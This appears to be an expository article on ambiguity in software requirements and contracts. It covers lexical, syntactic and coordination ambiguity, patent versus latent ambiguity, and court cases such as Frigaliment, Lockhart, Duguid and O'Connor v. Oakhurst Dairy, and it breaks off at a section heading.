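# Ambiguity detection in software requirements and contracts, and its use for checking AI-written plans

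## What ambiguity means in requirements and contracts

A software requirements specification sets out what a computer system must do, for the programmers who will build it. A contract sets out what each party owes the others. People write both mostly in ordinary language, so a sentence in either can be ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more plausible readings that would lead people to act differently. Requirements engineers, who write specifications, and lawyers, who draft contracts, have each developed ways to find ambiguous sentences before anyone acts on them.

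*From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) discusses contracts and software requirements together. Both set out in advance how people or machines should behave in every circumstance the writer can foresee, and in both a professional writes for a client from outside the profession. Both also rely on natural language, which contracts use throughout, apart from a little arithmetic. For software, Berry and colleagues cite a survey of businesses that needed it, in which 71.8% of the documents available for analysis were in common natural language and 5.3% were in a formalized language.

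The author is also often gone by the time others read the document. Requirements engineers move on to other projects before the programmers start work. The business people who negotiated a deal leave, and their successors know it only from the written contract. A will is carried out after its author has died. Readers therefore can't ask what a sentence meant, and two programmers whose code must work together may build on different assumptions, each sure that they followed the document.

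The same question now arises for plans that AI systems write. The system lists its intended steps in ordinary language, a person approves the list, and a machine carries it out. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clarity Is Not Assumed* that the wording matters because a language model given an ambiguous requirement typically turns it into one working program without asking which meaning the writer intended.

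### A working definition

A text is ambiguous if it has two plausible readings and there is some situation in which they demand different conduct. As a formula:

T is ambiguous ⇔ there are readings I, J ∈ R(T) and a situation s such that F(I, s) ≠ F(J, s)

T is the text, R(T) is the set of all its plausible readings, and I and J are two of those readings. The letter s stands for a situation that could arise while someone carries out the text, and F(I, s) is the conduct the text requires in that situation under reading I.

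An example from the requirements engineer Alan Davis shows why the formula needs the situation s. The requirement is "For up to 12 aircraft, the small display format shall be used", with the large format used otherwise. R(T) has two members, "up to and including 12" and "up to but excluding 12". Both readings require the small format for eleven aircraft and the large format for thirteen. They require different formats only for exactly twelve.

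Yang and colleagues use nearly the same definition for program code, but replace the situation with an input and the conduct with the expected output. One of their requirements asks for a function that removes duplicate occurrences from a list of integers. A programmer could interpret this as deleting every number that occurs more than once, or as keeping the first copy of each number. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, the first program returns 1, 3, 5 and the second returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Tests that use only lists without repeats would not reveal the difference.

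The word "plausible" is the weak part of the definition. The engineering association IEEE avoids it in its recommended practice for specifications, and counts a specification as unambiguous only if every requirement has a single interpretation. Berry and colleagues object that no specification meets this standard, because somebody will always understand a sentence differently. Davis proposed testing a sentence by giving it to ten people and seeing whether they agree on its meaning. This test can show that a sentence is ambiguous but can't rule ambiguity out, because an eleventh person may find another reading. Courts face the same difficulty and rely on the word "reasonable". In California, a contract is ambiguous when it is capable of two or more reasonable constructions. Either way, what belongs in R(T) depends on which readers one has in mind.

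Whether a text is ambiguous also depends on what its readers want it for. Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues point out in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering* that a feature request may have several readings for the programmer but only one for the accountant, if every version would cost the same to build.

### Vagueness, generality and missing information

Some loose expressions are general rather than ambiguous. In "We finally reached the bank", the word "bank" is ambiguous. It can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money, and no broader meaning covers both, so the speaker and hearer must each choose a meaning, and must choose the same one. In "Sue is visiting her cousin", the word "cousin" is general. The cousin may be a man or a woman, but nobody has to choose because one meaning covers both. The formula does not count generality as ambiguity, because an instruction to invite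 a cousin has a single reading, which the host can satisfy in more than one way.

The word "tall" is vague because it has borderline cases. A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more precisely won't settle the matter. In specifications, vagueness usually comes from phrases like "fast response time", which give nobody a way to check whether the finished program complies. Gervasi and colleagues describe an ambiguous sentence as offering a few separate meanings and a vague one as offering a continuous range. The writer resolves an ambiguity by choosing one meaning and resolves vagueness by setting a threshold, though an arbitrary number may miss what the client cared about.

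In conversation, vagueness and ambiguity overlap. Gervasi and colleagues describe an interview in which a customer wanted software to sketch an apartment's floor plan and asked if adjustments could be made "later". The word is vague but has one meaning, some time afterwards. The analyst still heard two possibilities: correcting the system's errors right after the sketch, or making changes after leaving the apartment to try out a new arrangement. The customer meant the second.

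Missing information also differs from ambiguity. Gause and Weinberg, in a book on requirements that Berry and colleagues draw on, imagine an order for a means of protecting a small group of people from the hostile elements of their environment. An igloo, a Bavarian castle or a space station would satisfy it. The main problem is that the order omits the cost, the size, the materials and the nature of the environment, which the reader can't recover by rereading it. Only "small group" is a problem of wording, since it could mean five people or a hundred.

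Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Gause and Weinberg count missing information as a source of ambiguity, while Yang and colleagues use "vagueness" for requirements that omit necessary details. Berry and colleagues concede that "ambiguity is ambiguous". The distinctions are still worth keeping, because a reviewer who finds two readings can ask the author which one is meant, but has to ask an open question about a gap.

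### The pump requirement and unconscious disambiguation

A reader who knows only the language will miss some ambiguities. The standard example comes from Parnas, Asmis and Madey's work on safety-critical software in nuclear power plants. The software was to shut off the pumps if the water level in a tank "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The level in this tank varies continuously, so the condition could refer to at least four different measures of the level over the past four seconds: its mean, its median, its minimum, or its root mean square (the square root of the average of the squared levels, which gives high water extra weight).

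The following table applies the four readings to three invented patterns of water.

| Level compared with 100 m | Still water at 101 m | Even waves, once a second, between 99 m and 105 m | Water at 99 m, rising to 105 m for one second in every four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101: pumps off | 102: pumps off | 100.5: pumps off |
| Median | 101: pumps off | 102: pumps off | 99: pumps run |
| Root mean square | 101: pumps off | about 102: pumps off | about 100.5: pumps off |
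| Minimum | 101: pumps off | 99: pumps run | 99: pumps run |

In still water the interpretations give the same result, and the minimum is the easiest to program. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the assumption. With large, rapid waves in the tank, the pumps could then keep running while the water was dangerously high, because every trough reset the condition. The root mean square is the standard interpretation in many other branches of engineering, and Berry and colleagues think this tank needed it. They admit that they missed the ambiguity too, because the text leading up to the requirement did not mention waves.

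The pump sentence is close to a case of missing information, but it counts as ambiguous because "remains above" has several competing technical senses for anyone who knows about the waves. *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) gives a simpler example of the same kind, "Generate a dial tone", which has one meaning within a single country but several in an international telephone system, because national standards conflict. The paper also cites a count from one requirements document, which contained 4 ambiguities that any attentive reader could spot and 54 that required knowledge of the project or its field. The proportion will vary between documents, but if this one is even roughly typical, a search for awkward grammar alone would miss most ambiguities.

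Berry and colleagues call what happened to the pump engineers unconscious disambiguation. A reader takes the first meaning that comes to mind without noticing that there are others. Don Gause, who co-wrote the shelter example, listed too much unconscious disambiguation among the five most important sources of requirements failure. Another source on his list was not knowing who is responsible for what.

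Ambiguity is hard to guard against because a reader who sees only one meaning thinks they have understood the requirement. Kamsties and colleagues note that many review checklists include the question of whether a requirement is ambiguous, which does little to help such a reader. Translating the requirement into a formal notation does not, by itself, solve the problem either. The engineer has to settle on one reading and may do so without noticing. If that reading is not the intended one, the formal requirement is unambiguous but wrong. The client's experts would know the intended meaning, but they often cannot read the notation.

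### Patent and latent ambiguity

When a specification is part of a contract, a dispute about its wording can end up in court. Judges care less about the linguistic source of an ambiguity than about who should bear the consequences, and to decide that, they ask how visible the ambiguity was. In the older definitions of *Black's Law Dictionary*, an ambiguity is patent if it appears on the face of the document, and latent if the words seem clear until an outside fact reveals a second meaning, as when the description of a piece of land turns out to fit two plots. American law on government contracts distinguishes the two by how obvious the ambiguity is. *73. Ambiguities*, a page of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual on civil litigation, defines a patent ambiguity as one glaring enough to alert a reasonable contractor, and a latent one as a term that is reasonably, but not obviously, open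 to more than one interpretation.

Whether an ambiguity is latent or patent decides whether *contra proferentem* applies. Under this rule, a court reads a doubtful clause against the party that drafted it, so a contractor who relied on a reasonable reading of a latent ambiguity in the government's text wins. If the ambiguity was patent, the contractor had a duty to ask about it before bidding and loses the benefit of the rule by not asking.

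In *Korte Construction Co. v. Secretary of the Army* (2026), the Federal Circuit applied the duty to a building specification. The Army had asked for a hangar at Tinker Air Force Base and required the builder to extend the "base wide" chilled water piping to the edge of the hangar's slab. The base had no such system to extend. Korte won the contract, worth about $72.8 million, and read it as excluding the chilled water pipes. When the Army later dropped the pipes and took back $493,639.43 for the work saved, Korte objected that it had never owed that work. The court sided with the Army on two grounds. First, the only reasonable reading required the pipes, because Korte's reading gave an express provision no meaning. Second, any remaining ambiguity was patent, and Korte had noticed the problem while preparing its price. A subcontractor had testified that the provision was "unbiddable and very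 poorly worded". The decision does not bind later courts, but it applies the settled doctrine that a bidder who sees such a problem and does not raise it takes the risk.

Courts are more lenient with a bidder who resolves an ambiguity without noticing it, provided the ambiguity was not glaring. The rule that protects such a bidder, *contra proferentem*, reads unclear terms against the party that wrote them, but it does not recover what the parties meant. The US Supreme Court made this point in *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019). An employee's arbitration agreement was unclear on whether employees could bring claims as a group, and a lower court had read it against the employer that wrote it. The Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for the majority that the rule applies only as a last resort, once a court has failed to discover the parties' intent, and that it rests on public policy,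 chiefly fairness between parties of unequal bargaining strength. The majority held that it could not replace the consent that federal arbitration law requires. The four dissenters disagreed about the outcome, and Justice Kagan defended the rule as a neutral one that treats all contracts alike.

Similar rules exist in international commerce. Article 4.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of contract rules quoted in UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, favors interpreting an unclear term against the party that supplied it. Many drafters try to avoid the rule with a clause that names all the parties as joint authors.

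### Precision and recall

Finding an ambiguity before signing a contract is cheaper than litigating it afterwards. Any method of finding ambiguities, whether a checklist or a program, flags some clear sentences and misses some ambiguous ones. Researchers measure these errors separately. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are ambiguous, and recall is the share of ambiguous sentences that the method flags.

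Suppose a contract has 100 sentences, 10 of them ambiguous, and a tool flags 20 sentences, including 8 of the ambiguous ones. Its precision is 8/20, or 40%, and its recall is 8/10, or 80%. A tool that flagged all 100 sentences would be useless, with 100% recall but only 10% precision.

Unconscious disambiguation is a reason to care more about recall. A reviewer can dismiss a false flag after a moment's thought, while a missed ambiguity may stay hidden until someone has built the wrong thing. But reviewers who see mostly false flags stop reading them. Kamsties and colleagues observed in 2001 that language-processing tools sometimes raised many more ambiguities than a human reader perceives, and that some developers reduced the number by having the tool settle on default interpretations, which only moved the unnoticed choice into the software. Recall figures also need caution, because they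 assume that somebody has found every real ambiguity, and Davis's eleventh reader might have found another.

### Deliberate ambiguity

A correctly flagged ambiguity does not always need to be rewritten. Goguen (1994), in *Requirements Engineering as the Reconciliation of Social and Technical Issues*, argued that the looseness of natural language can be an advantage early in a project. It lets requirements develop gradually, "without forcing too early a resolution of conflicts and ambiguities", before anyone knows what each option will cost. It also lets opposing sides reach a settlement by accepting a carefully ambiguous sentence, which Goguen thought was rather common in large government-financed projects.

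Mullery argues in *The Perfect Requirements Myth* (1996), as summarised by Berry and colleagues, that an unambiguous specification is out of reach because requirements change constantly. Trying to write one takes effort that the delivery contract may not allow for, and makes each later change far more work. Some ambiguity has to stay in the document for a time, perhaps well into design and implementation.

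Berry and colleagues also count Gause among those who accept ambiguity for a while. Gause holds that open conflict is useful because it exposes problems in the requirements, but that unnoticed ambiguity does damage because people base design decisions on their first reading.

Gervasi and colleagues compare what the writer and the reader each recognise as possible meanings. Their example is a library system that must send a notification "within a month". If the writer would accept any period of about that length, and the programmer knows this, one line of code that adds thirty days is enough. A programmer who doesn't see that latitude may build a full calendar with leap years, which is correct but wasteful. The outcome is worse when the writer had one exact period in mind and didn't notice that the word allows others. A programmer who then takes "month" loosely may build the wrong thing, and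 one who also sees only one meaning will get it right only by luck. Each additional reader makes a shared reading less likely, because testers and user manual writers have to guess the same way.

This defence of ambiguity applies only to sentences whose every reading the writer would accept. It doesn't cover Goguen's diplomatic sentence, which each side agrees to because it sees its own reading there. Neither side would be content with the other's reading, so somebody has to reopen the question before building starts. Berry and colleagues give an estimate that an error costs about ten times as much to fix during coding as during the writing of the requirements, and about two hundred times as much once the system is in use. Mullery's saving therefore applies mainly to sentences that a later change would have forced someone to rewrite anyway.

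## Words with several meanings and sentences with several structures

A sentence may have two readings because one of its words has two meanings (lexical ambiguity) or because a reader can group its words in two ways (syntactic ambiguity). Berry and colleagues treat these as two of four broad classes. The other two, semantic and pragmatic ambiguity, cover sentences whose words and grammar are clear but whose logic or context still allows more than one reading, for example when "it" could refer to two things.

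### Lexical ambiguity

Linguists subdivide lexical ambiguity by the history of the word. In homonymy, two words with separate origins share a spelling and a sound, as in the standard example, "bank". In polysemy, one word has acquired several related meanings, as "green" can mean a colour, unripe, or youthful. The distinction is not always clear, even for "bank". The dictionary entries that Berry and colleagues quote trace the money bank to an Italian word for a bench and the river bank to an Old Norse word, but connect both to the Old English *benc*, also meaning "bench".

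For someone drafting a document, how closely a word's meanings are related matters more than their history. Schane, in *Ambiguity and Misunderstanding in the Law*, observes that context usually settles a word like "bank". "I'll meet you at the bank" is clear if the speaker mentions having a check to cash. Related meanings are harder to separate because they turn up in the same contexts. For example, knowing that a contract is about poultry does little to show which of two senses of "chicken" is meant.

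Some polysemy is systematic: a whole family of nouns shares the same pair of meanings. "Building" can be a process or its product, so a rule that an inspector must approve the building before the bank releases any money could refer to the plans for the work or to the finished house. Other nouns can mean a single item or a type. If no library member may borrow the same book twice, a program will let a member borrow a second copy of a novel if it tracks copies, but not if it tracks titles. Berry and colleagues add a third pattern, current behavior versus general capability. "This is a fast car" may describe how fast the car is moving now or how fast it can go.

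These patterns are easy to overlook because the words are ordinary. Berry and colleagues cite a count from the *Oxford English Dictionary* in which the 500 most used words in English average 23 meanings each.

### Frigaliment and the meaning of "chicken"

In 1960 a federal court in New York had to choose between two related meanings of "chicken", a young bird and a bird of any age. Frigaliment, a Swiss company, had ordered frozen chickens in two sizes from B.N.S., a New York wholesaler. The larger birds were old stewing chickens. Frigaliment had expected young birds, fit for broiling and frying, and sued for breach of contract. Judge Friendly began his opinion in *Frigaliment Importing Co., Ltd., v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp* (1960) with "The issue is, what is chicken?" and noted that dictionaries give both meanings.

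The judge first looked at the wording of the two contracts, which were nearly identical. The one Schane quotes was for "US Fresh Frozen Chicken, Grade A, Government Inspected, Eviscerated". It specified 75,000 pounds of birds weighing 2½ to 3 pounds each, at $33 per hundred pounds, and 25,000 pounds of birds weighing 1½ to 2 pounds each, at $36.50. Its wording did not settle whether the larger birds had to be young, so the judge turned to evidence from outside the document.

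The parties had negotiated in German, and Frigaliment argued first that it had deliberately used the English word "chicken" because the German *Huhn* covers both *Brathuhn*, a broiler, and *Suppenhuhn*, a stewing bird. But "chicken" could be just as broad. Frigaliment also argued that the poultry trade used "chicken" for young birds only. Its three trade witnesses agreed, but people who knew the trade evidently did not rely on the word alone. One of the witnesses, who bought for a chain of Swiss cooperatives, admitted to specifying "broiler" when the chain wanted broilers. A supplier who took the narrow view likewise asked B.N.S. whether it wanted "fowl or frying chickens", according to Quimbee's *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. International Sales Corp*, a brief of the case for law students.

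B.N.S. replied that it was new to the business and knew of no special usage. One of its own trade witnesses, who operated a processing plant, testified that "chicken is everything except a goose, a duck, and a turkey." Another relied on the Department of Agriculture's classification, which included fowl along with broilers and fryers. B.N.S. also argued that nobody could buy young birds of the larger size at the contract price, and that Frigaliment should have known this.

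The judge found support for both meanings. As the plaintiff, Frigaliment had to show that the contract used the narrow one, and it lost because it could not. The ruling did not establish that the parties had agreed on the broad meaning. Like *contra proferentem*, the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not show a shared meaning.

Schane thinks the result also depended on the fact that the broad meaning of "chicken" includes the narrow one. Young chickens and stewing birds are both chickens in the broad sense, so Frigaliment did receive chickens of a kind. If it had ordered toy hens and received frozen poultry, Schane expects that the court would have found no valid agreement. The *Restatement of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, suggests that outcome even for the real case, because the two sides never agreed on the same thing. Schane answers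 that this would be right if the two dictionary meanings were the only evidence, but the court also had evidence about the negotiations and the trade. The point about inclusion is Schane's own interpretation, and the burden of proof explains the result without it.

Because the broad meaning includes the narrow one, a shipment of young birds would have satisfied both readings. The ambiguity could do harm only if the seller sent birds that fitted just the broad meaning, and the low price gave B.N.S. a reason to do that. The same pattern appears in *Shrum v. Zeltwanger*, a 1977 Wyoming case over a contract for 134 "cows". The buyer took the word to mean females that had calved, while the seller included heifers, which had not.

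Schane suspects that neither party to *Frigaliment* noticed that "chicken" was ambiguous when they made the deal, although both probably knew both meanings. The buyer assumed that only young birds were fit for a family meal, and the seller assumed that only old ones were available at that price. Each had a sensible reason to think of one meaning, and this kind of unconscious disambiguation can make people miss an ambiguity even when they know the vocabulary well.

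### Syntactic ambiguity

A sentence is syntactically ambiguous when its words can be grouped in more than one way, even if every word is clear. Berry and colleagues distinguish four subtypes. One of them, coordination ambiguity, involves "and", "or" and the modifiers of joined phrases. It raises enough problems to need separate treatment.

Analytical ambiguity occurs when the role of the words within a phrase is unclear. "The Tibetan history teacher" may be a teacher of Tibetan history or a history teacher from Tibet. Software documents contain many such strings of nouns and adjectives. A "new customer form" could be a form for new customers or a new form for all customers.

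Attachment ambiguity arises when a phrase can modify either of two parts of a sentence. In "The police shot the rioters with guns", the words "with guns" may describe the rioters or how the police shot them. The requirement "The system shall notify users with the mobile app" has the same structure. One programmer would notify only the people who have the app, perhaps by email. Another would notify everyone through the app, so users who had not installed it would receive nothing.

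Elliptical ambiguity is uncertainty about whether the writer has left a word out. "Perot knows a richer man than Trump" can mean that Perot knows a man richer than Trump is, or that Perot knows a man richer than any man Trump knows, with a second "knows" left out after "Trump". Suppose Trump has one billion dollars, the richest man Trump knows has ten billion, and the richest man Perot knows has five billion. The sentence is then true on the first reading and false on the second.

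### Counting the structures

Attachment ambiguities multiply when a sentence has several prepositional phrases (phrases such as "in the box" or "on the table"). The example in Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, is "Put the block in the box on the table". It has two structures:

- Put the block [in the box on the table].
- Put [the block in the box] on the table.

In the first structure, the block goes into a box that is on the table. In the second, the block is already in the box and goes onto the table. Adding "in the kitchen" raises the number of structures to five. The accompanying table groups them by what has to move.

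| What to move | Where to put it | Structures |
|---|---|---|
| the block | in the box on the table in the kitchen | 2 |
| the block in the box | on the table in the kitchen | 1 |
| the block in the box on the table | in the kitchen | 2 |

The first row has two structures because "in the kitchen" can attach to the table or to the box. The last row has two because "on the table" can attach to the box or to the block.

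The same method works for any number of phrases. Split the sentence at each possible point between the thing to move and its destination, multiply the number of structures on the left by the number on the right, and add up the results. For three phrases this gives 1×2 + 1×1 + 2×1 = 5. The totals form a well-known series, the Catalan numbers. For n prepositional phrases the number of structures is

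Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With three phrases that is 20 − 15, or 5 again. One to nine phrases give 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, 132, 429, 1,430 and 4,862 structures, and as the sentence gets longer each extra phrase multiplies the total by a factor that approaches four.

Church and Patil checked the series with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structures of a sentence. They gave it "It was the number of products", then "It was the number of products of products", and so on. The parser found exactly the predicted number of structures each time, up to 4,862 for nine "of products" phrases.

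### Why a parse count is a poor measure of risk

Most of these structures make no difference to what anyone does. If the box is on the table and the table is in the kitchen, then the box is in the kitchen, so the two structures in the first row describe the same action, as do the two in the last row. The five structures therefore describe only three different actions. With nine phrases, there are only nine places to split the sentence between the object and its destination, so nearly all of the 4,862 structures describe the same action as another structure.

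People don't consider even the remaining readings one by one. Church and Patil note that such constructions are very difficult for most parsing programs but apparently not for people. People use what they know about the world. "The police shot the rioters with banners" has the same two structures as the sentence about guns, yet nobody takes it to mean that the police fired banners. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) gives the example "All persons have a unique national insurance number". Grammatically, this could mean that the whole population shares one number, but most readers never think of that meaning because it is so ridiculous.

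A sentence with few possible structures can therefore be more dangerous than one with many. "Notify users with the mobile app" has only two, but a programmer who picks the wrong one will write the wrong program. The dispute in *Frigaliment* was over the meaning of a word, so a parser that found a single structure for the order would have given no warning. The same is true of the pump requirement. A reader who unconsciously discards thousands of absurd structures may also discard a sensible one.

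It is more useful for a reviewer to ask whether a competent writer could have meant one of the other readings than to count the sentence's possible structures. Answering that question requires knowledge of the subject, which counting structures does not.

### Overlapping classes and different repairs

Berry and colleagues state that their classification of ambiguity "is not mutually exclusive". They list coordination ambiguity as both syntactic and semantic, and their example "No one has seen a pig with wings" is ambiguous in two ways. It has an attachment ambiguity because "with wings" can grammatically describe either the pig or what people see with. It also has a scope ambiguity because either "no one" or "a pig" can govern the other. The sentence may mean that nobody has seen any winged pig, or that there is a particular winged pig that nobody has seen.

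The pig sentence contains two separate ambiguities, and a reader can resolve one without resolving the other. "Every student thinks she is a genius" contains a single ambiguity that belongs to several classes. "She" can vary with "every student", so that each student thinks she herself is a genius, or it can refer to one particular woman whom all the students consider a genius. Berry and colleagues find scope, referential and deictic ambiguity here (a deictic word gets its reference from the surrounding situation). A reader doesn't need to choose among these classes, because deciding who "she" is resolves all of them.

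Lexical and syntactic ambiguity can be closely linked, because choosing a word's part of speech can rule out some structures. Church and Patil analyze the fragment "to total with products near profits", in which "total" may be a noun or a verb. If it is a noun, the fragment has three prepositional phrases and five possible structures. If it is a verb, the fragment has two prepositional phrases and two possible structures, for seven in all.

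The classes are still useful to a drafter because they need different repairs. The usual remedy for lexical ambiguity is a glossary or a narrower word. "Broiler" would have protected Frigaliment. Berry and colleagues warn that a glossary takes considerable effort to write and check, though a team can reuse it on later projects in the same field. A glossary also helps only with words that somebody thought to define.

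Writers can make "Tibetan history teacher" unambiguous by marking the grouping with brackets, as some style guides for requirements recommend, or by rewriting it as "teacher of Tibetan history". A glossary would not help, because the meaning of each word is already clear. Moving a phrase is often enough to fix an attachment ambiguity. In Schane's example, "John asked Bill to leave on Wednesday", Wednesday could be the day of the asking or of the leaving. "On Wednesday, John asked Bill to leave" makes it the day of the asking. Writers can resolve an elliptical ambiguity by supplying the missing verb, as in "a richer man than Trump does" or "a richer man than Trump is".

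If a sentence has two kinds of ambiguity, fixing one may not fix the other. For example, changing "a pig with wings" to "a winged pig" rules out the reading in which someone sees with wings, but "No one has seen a winged pig" still has both of its scope readings.

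## Which words in a list a modifier covers

Coordination ambiguity often arises when a list ends with a modifier, a phrase that limits the words it applies to. For example, the requirement "The program shall delete drafts, logs and backups older than 90 days" has two readings. On the narrow reading, the age limit covers only the backups, so the program deletes every draft and log, even new ones. On the wide reading, the limit covers all three, so the program deletes only files older than 90 days.

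Let D, L and B be the sets of drafts, logs and backups, and O the set of files older than 90 days. The program then deletes:

- Narrow reading: D ∪ L ∪ (B ∩ O)
- Wide reading: (D ∪ L ∪ B) ∩ O

The sign ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what they have in common. The two results differ only in the newer drafts and logs, so someone who tests the program on year-old files would notice nothing wrong.

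American courts have seen this problem in statutes so often that they have a named rule of interpretation, or canon, for each reading.

### Two opposite canons

In *Barnhart v. Thomas* (2003), Justice Scalia wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that, under the last-antecedent rule, a reader should ordinarily take a limiting phrase as "modifying only the noun or phrase that it immediately follows". Under this rule, only the backups in the example have to be old.

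The series-qualifier canon gives the wide reading. The U.S. Supreme Court's version in *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021) comes from a treatise by Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under it, a modifier that follows a "straightforward, parallel construction" of nouns or verbs "normally applies to the entire series". "Drafts, logs and backups" is a parallel series of nouns, so all three have to be old. Goldfarb, in *The Scalia/Garner canons*, calls the two defaults "diametrically opposed".

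The last-antecedent rule is much older than the series-qualifier canon. Randall and Solan (2023), in *Legal Ambiguities*, trace it to a Latin maxim, found in English case reports of the early 1600s, that already had an exception where "the meaning hinders". The series-qualifier canon got its name much more recently, and some scholars say nobody proposed it as a canon before Scalia and Garner's 2012 treatise. But the Supreme Court had been applying modifiers to whole lists since at least 1920.

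### Barnhart and the house party

Pauline Thomas worked as an elevator operator until her employer eliminated the job in 1995. She applied for disability benefits, which the law gave to people who could not do their "previous work" or "any other kind of substantial gainful work which exists in the national economy". An official found that she could still operate an elevator. Thomas argued that hardly any such jobs were left, which mattered only if the phrase "which exists in the national economy" covered her previous work as well as other work.

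The appeals court thought it did, because the words "any other" imply that the previous work is one example of the work described. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Scalia imagined parents who leave a teenage son alone for the weekend and warn him not to "throw a party or engage in any other activity that damages the house". If he throws a party and nothing breaks, he still deserves punishment. The parents may have worried about underage drinking or wanted to avoid an argument about what counts as damage. Congress could likewise have used whether a person can do an old job as a quick test of whether they can do some job.

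The example depends heavily on what people think of teenage parties. Suppose the parents had said "cook dinner or engage in any other activity that damages the house". The grammar is the same, but few sons would expect to be punished for cooking dinner without damaging the house. Scalia called the rule "not an absolute". The Court accepted the government agency's narrow reading as reasonable, which was enough under the doctrine then in force, and did not hold that it was the only correct one.

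### Lockhart and two views of the same list

In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court split six to two over which words in a list a modifier covered. Avondale Lockhart had pleaded guilty to possessing child pornography. The law set a ten-year minimum sentence for offenders with an earlier conviction under a state law about "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier conviction was for sexual abuse of his 53-year-old girlfriend. If "involving a minor or ward" applied to all three offenses, that conviction did not count, and the sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months. If it applied only to the last, he faced at least 120 months.

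In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), Justice Sotomayor applied the last-antecedent rule for the majority. She imagined a baseball manager who asks scouts to find a catcher who defends well, a fast shortstop or a pitcher from last year's champions. The scouts would look for the pitcher on the champion team and for the other two on any team. Justice Kagan answered in dissent with the example of a friend who wants to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie". The friend would not be satisfied with an actor from some other film.

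Both examples are convincing because their lists are worded differently. The catcher and the shortstop already have their own descriptions, which makes it harder to apply the final modifier to them too, whereas the actor and the director have none. The crimes in the statute fall somewhere between. Sotomayor thought their wording was too varied for a reader to apply the modifier to all of them, but Kagan saw a list of parallel terms.

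The two justices disagreed even about an invented request. Sotomayor imagined a friend asking for "tart lemons, sour lemons, or sour fruit from Mexico", and thought that someone who brought back lemons from California could fairly claim to have done as asked. Kagan was certain that the friend wanted only Mexican produce.

The majority also pointed to a chapter of federal law whose first three headings are "Aggravated sexual abuse", "Sexual abuse" and "Sexual abuse of a minor or ward". Congress seemed to have copied that list, and only the last crime in it requires a minor or ward. The majority added that the wide reading makes the first two items redundant, since any sexual abuse of a minor is also abusive sexual conduct involving a minor. Kagan replied that the narrow reading creates just as much redundancy, because "sexual abuse" without a limit already includes the other two crimes. She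 also cited a Senate report that described the provision as covering convictions under "any State child abuse law".

### Duguid and Justice Alito's doubts

Five years later Sotomayor wrote for the Court again, this time choosing the wide reading. Noah Duguid had no Facebook account, but Facebook kept texting him about attempts to log in to one. He sued under a 1991 law against automatic dialing, which covered equipment with the capacity to "store or produce telephone numbers to be called ...". Facebook's system stored numbers but did not use such a generator, so Duguid needed the modifier to cover only "produce". The Court rejected that reading, quoting a treatise co-written by Duguid's lawyer, Bryan Garner.

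Sotomayor gave several reasons besides the series-qualifier canon. The two verbs are linked by a shared object, "telephone numbers to be called". The comma before the modifier suggests that it covers both verbs. Duguid's reading would have made nearly every modern mobile phone an illegal autodialer, since these phones store and dial numbers. The last-antecedent rule would not have helped Duguid, because the words nearest the modifier are "telephone numbers to be called", not "produce".

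All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Alito wrote separately to object to how much weight the canon carried. To show that the wide reading is natural, Sotomayor had imagined a teacher who forbids students to complete or check homework, using homework-help websites. Nobody would take this as a ban on doing homework at all. Alito replied that this has little to do with syntax, because if the rule said "destroy" instead of "complete", nobody would conclude that students may destroy their homework if they don't use the websites. He also gave counterexamples to the canon, including "On Saturday, he relaxes and exercises vigorously" and a ban on hunting "rhinos and giraffes with necks longer than three feet".

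The majority agreed that canons are not inflexible, but noted that Alito's examples differ grammatically from the statute. It also defended canons as a way for judges to check their own sense of what words commonly mean. Alito's homework example is harder to dismiss, because it keeps the majority's grammar and changes one verb. *The So-Called Series-Qualifier Canon* (Crews, 2021) concludes that Alito's intuitions were "exactly right".

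### The missing comma in Oakhurst Dairy

Sometimes the doubt is about where the last item of a list begins. "For want of a comma, we have this case," wrote Judge Barron (2017), in *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy*, for the federal appeals court that covers Maine. State law denied overtime pay for a list of activities with perishable food: canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, "packing for shipment or distribution". The last words have two structures:

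- [packing for shipment] or [distribution]
- packing for [shipment or distribution]

Oakhurst's delivery drivers distributed food but did not pack it. The first structure would deny them overtime, and the second would not.

Oakhurst's best argument was that writers normally put a conjunction before the last item of a list, and the only one here, "or", comes before "distribution". If "packing" began the last item, no conjunction would come before that item. Oakhurst also argued that "shipment" and "distribution" mean the same thing, so one of the words would be redundant if "packing" covered both. It attributed the missing comma to Maine's drafting manual, under which legislators should not put a comma before the last item of a series.

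The drivers pointed out that every activity certainly on the list ended in "-ing", while "distribution" matched "shipment". They took "shipment" to mean sending goods by an outside carrier and "distribution" to mean delivering them oneself, a distinction Oakhurst's own organization chart seemed to make. The drafting manual also warned writers to be careful when an item in a series has a modifier.

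Barron found neither side's argument decisive, and the law's history and purpose did not settle the question. The court therefore applied a Maine rule, comparable to *contra proferentem*, that favors workers when a wage law is ambiguous.

Bloomberg Law's *Oakhurst Dairy's $5M Settlement Driven by Grammar Rules* (2018) puts the number of drivers at 127. They had sought more than $10 million and settled for $5 million, the Associated Press (2018) reported. By then, the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Update the Statutes Governing the Bureau of Labor Standards* had rewritten the list, separating the activities with semicolons and changing "distribution" to "distributing". The new wording adopted the company's reading and applied retroactively to 1995, except to cases already pending on the day before Barron's decision.

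### Whether canons make a sentence predictable

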